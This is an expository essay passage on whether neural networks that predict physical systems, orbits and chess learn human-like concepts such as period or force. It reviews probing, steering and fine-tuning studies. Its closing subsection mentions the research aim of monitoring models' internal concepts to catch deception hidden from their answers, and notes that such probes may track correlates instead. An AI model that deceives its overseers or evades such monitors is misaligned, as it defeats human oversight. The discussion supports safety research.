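In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) corrected an invariant instead of swapping it. Bao trained DreamerV3, a network that can predict video, on 204 clips of a frictionless pendulum, then searched for a polynomial in the hidden state that stays constant within a clip but differs between clips. In three separately trained networks, the polynomial correlated with the true energy at 0.967 to 0.975. In six untrained networks, the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.908. In networks trained on a damped pendulum, they were at most 0.09, so the search doesn't find an energy-like constant in every network.

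While the network received real frames, this quantity stayed nearly constant, as it would for any accurate encoding of a frictionless pendulum's state. Once the network had to continue without new frames, the quantity drifted. At every step, Bao pushed the hidden state back towards the starting value:

$$z \leftarrow z - \alpha\,\big(C(z)-C_0\big)\,\frac{\nabla C(z)}{\|\nabla C(z)\|^2}$$

Here z is a vector of twelve coordinates of the hidden state, C is the polynomial, C₀ is its value at the start, and α is the strength of the correction. The gradient ∇C points in the direction in which C rises fastest.

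At the highest strength, the correction lowered the error over 50 frames by 2.9, 3.3 and 3.5 per cent in the three networks. Corrections based on random polynomials usually raised the error, by a median of 54 per cent. But in one network, 3 of the 20 random polynomials gave better results, and the best lowered the error by 21.9 per cent. Bao fitted the polynomial and tested the correction on the same 52 clips, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

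Bao concludes that the network learned a physical constraint and then violated it. A simpler explanation is that the network learned to update the state step by step, as in the rule for θ and v, and that small errors in these updates also changed the energy. Restoring the energy would then improve the forecast by correcting part of the error in the state, even if the network never used the energy in its calculations.

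### Steering a simulated flow

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, intervened on Walrus, the large model in which Rosenfeld and Sonnewald later looked for enstrophy. They averaged its activations over simulations of flows with vortices, did the same for smooth flows, and took the difference:

$$\Delta = \text{average}(a \mid \text{vortices}) - \text{average}(a \mid \text{smooth flow})$$

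Then, at every step of a new forecast, they added a multiple of Δ to the activations of the last layer before the decoder and rescaled the result to the activations' original length.

When Fear and colleagues subtracted Δ from a flow with two vortices, the vortices faded and the flow became smooth. They point out that this alone proves little. Walrus predicts changes from one moment to the next, so an intervention that cancelled those changes would also keep the initially smooth flow smooth. But adding Δ to a smooth flow produced vortices, which were faint at low strengths and well formed at moderate strengths.

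The same method gave a direction for diffusion, which blurred or sharpened the boundary between fluids. It also gave a direction for speed, from simulations of identical physics sampled at two frame rates. If a model receives only every second snapshot, everything seems to happen twice as fast. Adding the speed direction made a vortex form earlier, and subtracting it delayed the vortex. Of the fluid experiments, this one comes closest to changing the period of a motion.

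Some of the directions also worked in other systems. Fear and colleagues averaged the vortex direction over all positions in the flow, then added it to Walrus's activations for a fluid heated from below, and convection increased. In a simulation of two gases, the vortex direction increased rotation, and the speed direction made the shock fronts move faster. In a simulated chemical reaction, where there is no fluid to rotate, the vortex direction turned moving spots into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have an abstract representation of rotation.

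Fear and colleagues judged these results by eye, and some of them look wrong. Subtracting the vortex direction should flatten the pressure differences in a flow, but it inverted them. Averaging the direction over positions fixed this, but adding the averaged direction produced smaller, less well-formed vortices. In flows far from forming vortices, the direction had to be added so strongly that the pressure and velocity became completely unphysical. A small addition was enough in flows already close to forming vortices, but such flows are unstable, so many other disturbances might also produce vortices in them. The paper reports no comparison with random directions of the same size.

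The vortex could also appear because Δ was added just before the decoder. If the decoder were linear, this would add the average difference between the outputs for the two kinds of flow. The forecast would then show a vortex even if Walrus's own calculations used nothing like vorticity. This explanation works less well for the chemical spirals, because a direction averaged over positions does not contain the shape of a vortex.

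*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a small network to show that an intervention can have exactly the intended effect even by a route that the network never normally uses. The network has three hidden units. The first stores a number x but has no connection to the output. The second is always 0 but has a connection of weight 2. The third stores x and has a connection of weight 1, so the output normally comes entirely from this unit. For x = 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Suppose we then swap in the value from x = 3 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The activations become (2, 1, 1), and the second unit raises the output to 3, as if we had set the third unit to 3.

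One safeguard is to swap the whole layer as well, because this leaves the second unit at 0. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a language model in which swapping one misleading direction lowered the measured preference for the right answer by 46.7 per cent, but swapping the entire layer hardly lowered it. The paper also cites a reply by Wu and others, who argue that such effects can still be meaningful. In Walrus, the check would be to replace all the activations of a smooth flow with those of a flow that has vortices. If that had less effect than adding Δ alone, Δ would probably be acting through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

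The speed direction would be the easiest to test with numbers. If adding it halves the time until a vortex forms, it should also halve the time the vortex takes to turn once, and leave the vortex the same size at each stage of its growth. Fear and colleagues compared frames taken at the same moment, which can show that one vortex is ahead of another but not that the whole flow runs at a different rate.

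## What can a person do with the concept of period that a network may not?

A network can store a pendulum's period and use it in every forecast, yet have no more of a concept of period than a thermostat has of temperature. People who understand the concept can also use it to answer questions that never came up while they were learning about pendulums.

### Four abilities and how to test for them

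A person who has the concept of period can use it to compare very different things. A one-metre pendulum has a period of 2.01 seconds, and so does the current in a circuit with a coil of 1 henry and a capacitor of 0.102 farads. To find out whether a network trained on several kinds of oscillator represents period the same way in each, researchers could fit a linear probe for the period to pendulums alone, then apply it unchanged to circuits and clocks. The sharp ticks of a clock make a better test than the current in a circuit, because a pendulum in small swings and a circuit both trace a cosine wave and can give the network identical numbers.

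A person who knows that quadrupling the length doubles the period can also work out the period of a long pendulum, even if they have only seen short ones. A network trained on short pendulums may have learned a rule that works only for those lengths, like the straight line in the R² example in the first section.

On the Moon, where gravity is 1.62 m/s², a one-metre pendulum has a period of 4.94 seconds. Whether predicting this requires more understanding depends on what the network receives. If it receives only the angle over time, a one-metre pendulum on the Moon is indistinguishable from a 6.06-metre pendulum on Earth, so the task is the same as predicting the period of a longer pendulum. If the network also receives the length, the Moon is a separate test, because the network has to infer from a short recording that the usual relation between length and timing no longer holds.

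A person can say what "period" means. Language models can also recite a definition, so it is more useful to test whether a network can pick out the right quantity from a few examples. Researchers could continue training (fine-tune) the network on a few recordings labeled with their periods, then test it on pendulums whose lengths and energies vary independently.

A person can also discover a mistake. Someone who shares Galileo's belief that amplitude doesn't matter can release two equal pendulums side by side, one from 5° and one from 60°, and watch them fall out of step. After seeing this with one-metre pendulums, they will expect it with half-metre ones too, whose period is 1.42 seconds for small swings and 1.52 seconds at 60°. Researchers could take a network trained only on small swings, train it on a few wide swings of a pendulum of one length, and check whether its forecasts improve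 for other lengths.

| What a person can do | Test on a network | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a clock, a swing and a circuit | Apply a probe fitted to pendulums to other oscillators | Each system needs its own probe |
| Reason about a longer string or the Moon | Ask about lengths or gravity outside the training range | Forecasts are good only inside the range |
| Define the term | Fine-tune on a few labelled periods, then vary length and energy independently | The output follows the length or the energy |
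| Discover an error | Train on small swings, add wide swings of one length, test other lengths | Only the forecasts for that length improve |

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

The experiment that comes closest to the third test is in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, where Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts planets' orbits can apply what it has learned to forces. Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Newton's law of gravitation explained that shape and also applied to many problems unrelated to predicting orbits.

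They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The network received the positions so far and predicted the next ones. Its R² was above 0.9999, though repeating the last position would already give about 0.998, by the paper's error figures. The transformer's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, so it had certainly learned to predict orbits.

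To test for more than that, Vafa and colleagues designed an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another. In Newton's mechanics, everything about an orbit's future follows from its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network has learned this, it should also rely on the state when it learns a new task from a few examples. The procedure is:

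1. Make up a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a random weighted sum of its components.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 examples of this quantity.
3. Record its outputs for orbits that were not among the examples.
4. Go back to the original network and repeat with another quantity, 100 times in all.
5. For each pair of inputs, calculate how closely the outputs agree across all the fine-tuned networks:

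$$\hat I(x_i,x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j))^2\big]$$

Here D is one of the small datasets and m̂_D is the network after fine-tuning on it. The "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, goes through the same steps. If the oracle's outputs agree on a pair of inputs, the network's outputs should agree on that pair too.

The same procedure would work for pendulums, using made-up quantities that depend only on the period. Pendulums A and B, which have equal periods, should then always receive the same output, while C and D should usually receive different ones.

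The orbit network did badly. Its outputs were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in similar states.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on real forces. They gave it 1 per cent of the force vectors for the planets of our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. For thousands of other systems, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions. Newton's law is

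$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. From the oracle's predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

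These formulas are meaningless, and they don't show that the network had five laws of its own, such as one that takes the sine of a distance plus 8,569. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and if the predictions fit no simple law, it returns whatever combination of sines and exponentials happens to suit the sample. The experiment therefore shows that the predicted forces did not depend on mass and distance in any consistent way.

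One might object that the network could not have known the forces, because a planet much lighter than its star follows practically the same orbit whatever its mass, while the force on it is proportional to its mass. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two labelled moments from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Two other results are stronger evidence against this objection. In the test on our own solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which removes the mass. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion around their common centre reveals both masses. The formula from that network, m₁/eʳ, was still not Newton's law.

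Vafa and colleagues found a clue to what the networks learned instead by studying the board game Othello. They took a network trained on lists of moves and fine-tuned it to output the whole board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board often allowed the same next moves as the real one. Predicting the next move had required only enough information about the board to determine which moves were legal.

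Even so, the training was useful for other tasks. A transformer trained on Othello and then fine-tuned to tell which player had more pieces was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the same design without the Othello training. Vafa and colleagues also claim that networks with better scores on their probe transfer better to such tasks. But they give the correlations without signs, and a recalculation from their published scores yields negative correlations of nearly the same size, meaning that the networks with better scores were less accurate. The Othello scores have therefore not been shown to predict how well a network will transfer, though the force experiments don't depend on them.

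In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models the positions of planets and a few force values, without saying they were forces. The models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) mostly filled in the missing values poorly, although texts about Newton's law must have been common in their training data. A model can evidently reproduce a law in words but fail to recognize a case of it in a column of numbers. The test covered only five solar systems and models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about newer models.

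### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. Liu's team added three assumptions, none of which refers to gravity.

**Nearby places are similar.** Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own random vector, so at the start of training nothing indicated that two bins were neighbours. After training, a linear probe could read the coordinates from the vectors with an R² of only 0.86. Plotted along the best linear directions, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues call this a deal-breaker, because a network can't calculate a distance without a good map. That may be too strong. The network's forecasts were very accurate, so it presumably recovered the map in some nonlinear form, which Liu and colleagues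 accept is possible. Their remedy is to use fewer bins or, better, to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

**Small errors should not grow.** With ordinary numbers, each forecast becomes the input for the next, so errors accumulated and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which teaches the network to correct for slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks using ordinary numbers beat those using bins at every dataset size.

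**Only the immediate past matters.** Even with these two changes, the network did not compute forces precisely. Liu and colleagues then varied the context length, which is the number of past positions that the network receives. The table shows how well a linear probe could read two groups of quantities:

| Quantities | R² with 2 positions | R² with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
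| Size, shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a long context, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. With only two positions, it seems to calculate the force and then the next step, as Newton would have.

The force could hardly be missing from the two-position network. If r_n is the planet's present position, Δt the time step and a the force per unit of mass, then for short steps

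$$r_{n+1} \approx 2r_n - r_{n-1} + a\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms are a weighted sum of the inputs, so only the force is left to compute. The restriction leaves few workable alternatives, as it does with the angular momentum in SciNet's bottleneck.

This shortcut works only because every orbit in the data is around the same sun. In the solar systems that Vafa and colleagues simulated, the star's mass varied from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's. Two positions of a planet are compatible with any of these masses, so a network given only two could not have made accurate predictions. It would need at least three positions to estimate the star's pull. The same is true of a pendulum of unknown length.

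For finding an invariant, the ellipse is a more interesting result than the force, although Liu and colleagues treat the force as the deeper discovery and the ellipse as curve-fitting. The force changes from moment to moment, but the ellipse stays the same and determines the planet's period. If a is now half the length of the ellipse, and the units are such that the sun's pull has strength 1, the period is 2π√(a³). For the orbits in the experiment, a linear function of a fits the period with an R² of 0.99. The long-context network therefore contains the orbital period in another form, much as SciNet contains a spring's period.

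The networks with longer contexts also made more accurate forecasts. Liu and colleagues speculate, but do not demonstrate, that a force-based network would do better in situations unlike its training data. This is plausible, since the law of force stays the same when the orbits change.

Liu and colleagues' results show that prediction alone doesn't explain the failure that Vafa and colleagues found. The form of the input and the length of the context strongly affect what a transformer learns from orbits. But Liu and colleagues describe the failure as one of the network's internal representations, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested what the network does after fine-tuning. A linear probe with an R² of 0.999 shows that the force can be decoded, but not that the network would apply it to a new task after a few examples, which the orbit network could not do. To settle the matter, someone would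 have to fine-tune the two-position network on 1 per cent of the forces and see whether it predicts the rest.

### Chess concepts that people can learn from a network

We know which concept to look for with orbits, but a chess network may have found something that no person has a name for. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many correspondences between the program's representations and human chess concepts, even though it trained without human games.

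Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people do not have. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, which has to be useful for a task and free of irrelevant information. Like a linear probe, their method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction v in a hidden layer. But it needs no labels. AlphaZero considers many continuations from a position and chooses one. The method takes the activations z⁺ along the chosen continuation and z⁻ along a worse one, and solves

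$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ at every move } t$$

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's components. Making it small sets most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple. The constraint requires the concept to be more strongly present in the line that AlphaZero chooses. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something.

Many such directions would be useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if another AI program learned faster from positions that illustrate it. The concept also had to contain information specific to AlphaZero's games. To see where in the network such information might be, they ran 17,184 positions through it. In two of the later layers, the activations for AlphaZero's games spread over more dimensions than those for grandmasters' games.

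They then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They showed the players positions together with AlphaZero's moves, without defining anything in words. In one example, most players would continue their attack by capturing a pawn or piece with the rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This is the only way to keep the advantage, although it seems to relieve the pressure on the opponent.

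After this training, the players found AlphaZero's moves more often than before, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. Schut and colleagues say cautiously that the results "suggest an improvement". A before-and-after comparison of four people can't support much more, since they may also have improved by getting used to this type of puzzle or learning to expect surprising moves. Still, agreement with AlphaZero on new positions is better evidence of a shared concept than a label attached to a hidden unit. A physicist could learn about the period in a similar way, from groups of pendulums that keep time together, before anyone had named it.

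Another chess experiment tested whether human concepts in a network survive a change of setting. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level. They fitted probes for six concepts, such as control of the centre, on ordinary positions, then applied the probes to 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places but keeps the strategic principles. This resembles fitting a probe for a pendulum's period on Earth and using it on the Moon.

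Accuracy fell for every concept. One type of probe recognized knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) with 83.6 per cent accuracy in ordinary positions and 72.4 per cent in Chess960 positions. Lomasov and colleagues put the overall drop at 10 to 20 per cent and conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns. But the drops in their table range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, so much of what the probes detected carried over to Chess960. Probes fitted only to Chess960 positions were no better at recognizing outposts there, so the concept may simply be harder to read in unfamiliar positions.

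They also found that accuracy fell from as much as 85 per cent in the early layers to between 50 and 65 per cent in layer 15. They take this to mean that the network's thinking becomes alien as it gets closer to choosing a move. A less dramatic possibility is that the later layers keep only what matters for the move, or keep the concepts in a form that these probes can't detect.

### Does a machine concept need its own word?

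If we call a hidden unit "the period", we may assume that it behaves like a period in every respect. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, want researchers to coin new words for what they find in networks. Their example is a unit in a language model that its discoverers named the sentiment neuron, which tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would write sentiment with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

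They argue that a good word also has the right level of detail. A complete list of a network's weights is exact but useless for communication, and a statement like "it doesn't mind giving up material" is too vague to predict much. A word such as "house" is between these extremes, and we can combine it with other words. The same is true of "period", which we can use in sentences about tides, clocks and heartbeats that no formula for a pendulum covers.

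Hewitt and colleagues put the proposal into practice by adding new words to a language model without changing its weights. They trained a vector for each word on examples of preferred answers. One word stood for a human notion of length and made the model follow limits on answer length. Another stood for the model's own notion of a good answer, and they used it to study which answers the model rates highly.

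In physics, existing words are largely enough if we are willing to use many of them. If a bottleneck unit stores the length plus 0.266 times the energy, that phrase describes it completely. Hewitt and colleagues accept that long descriptions are often possible but consider them too clumsy to think with. They also admit that having a word for something is not the same as understanding it. For a pendulum network, a label like "period-M" would be sensible at first, and tests with equal-period pendulums could then justify dropping the M. ConSciNet's "length-like" variable has a similarly cautious label.

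### Do capable networks arrive at the same concepts?

This would matter less if networks came to share our concepts as they improved. Hewitt and colleagues expect the opposite, because a system that surpasses people will do things that people don't yet know how to do. The best-known argument for convergence is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and others proposed in 2024. It holds that networks trained on different data with different objectives "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces", as *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) quotes it.

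That paper also lists reasons why it might be true. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one. For example, a network that forecasts only a pendulum's small swings can store either the length or the period, but the length alone is not enough if the network also has to forecast wide swings, circuits and clocks. More tasks would not settle the choice between period and frequency, however, since they are equally useful.

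Researchers often measure convergence between two networks by comparing nearest neighbours. They run the same inputs through both and count how many of each input's nearest neighbours, the inputs with the most similar activations, are the same in the two networks. Among the four pendulums in the table of equal periods, A's nearest neighbour is B in a network that stores only the period, D in one that stores only the length, and C in one that stores only the energy Ē. If all the swings were small, the period and length networks would give almost the same neighbours and would seem to have converged.

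*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that there is no consensus on what the networks converge to. Other papers from 2026 disagree about how much converges:

- *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected similarity scores for agreement that could arise by chance. Larger models still agreed more about nearest neighbours, but their growing agreement on a global measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), largely disappeared.
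- Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that this disappearance can result from the way the correction treats the best-matching layers, so global convergence remains an open question.
- *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that convergence does extend to the overall pattern of which inputs are related, but weakens as the comparison demands closer agreement on actual distances.

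Two networks can also have similar representations without having learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Their average CKA was 0.612 after training, but 0.864 for untrained models. The trained models were also most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The paper concludes that the similarity remaining after training comes from shared architecture and data rather than from a common model of reality. The results don't quite prove this, because trained networks could be similar for different reasons than untrained ones. But they show that a similarity score, like a probe's R², means little without an untrained baseline.

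*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection called the disjunction problem. If a unit responds to two things that always occur together, it is unclear what makes it represent one rather than the other. Measuring the similarity between networks doesn't settle this, since two networks trained on small swings could match perfectly whether they represent length or period. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses a representation in its tasks, as fine-tuning tests do.

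There is little direct evidence about networks that model physical change. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the question as largely unexplored for networks that predict how an environment responds to actions. Physics experiments on small networks give some reason for doubt. Chen and colleagues' program produced different variables each time they restarted it, and transformers trained on the same orbits tended to represent either forces or ellipses, depending on the context length. These results show that two networks can predict the same motion accurately without representing it the same way, though they don't refute a hypothesis about increasingly capable models.

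Agreement among networks would not show that they agree with people, either. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives the prediction that if brains also share the common representation, language models should resemble brain activity more closely as they grow and improve. Even that would only be a similarity of patterns, and people whose brains respond similarly to a swinging pendulum can still disagree about whether amplitude affects its period.

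### Why AI safety researchers care

Some researchers hope to supervise advanced AI systems by monitoring their internal concepts, for example to notice deception that doesn't show in their answers. A LessWrong post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, connects the chess research to this aim. It cites work by Zou and others (2023) on using representations to monitor and control AI behaviour. It also cites Collin Burns's argument that methods for finding concepts without human labels should still work on systems more capable than people.

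Monitoring of this kind assumes that the network's concept corresponds to ours, even in situations nobody has tested. A probe for deception might instead follow something that usually accompanies it, such as an unusual topic, just as a probe for the period may follow the length. We can use a formula to build two pendulums that differ in length but have the same period, but we have no formula for building two conversations that differ only in whether the model is being honest. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the correspondence between networks' concepts and ours is still poor. They ask why, if researchers had already found reliable concepts of safety inside models, the companies' safety teams aren't using them instead of relying on better training data.
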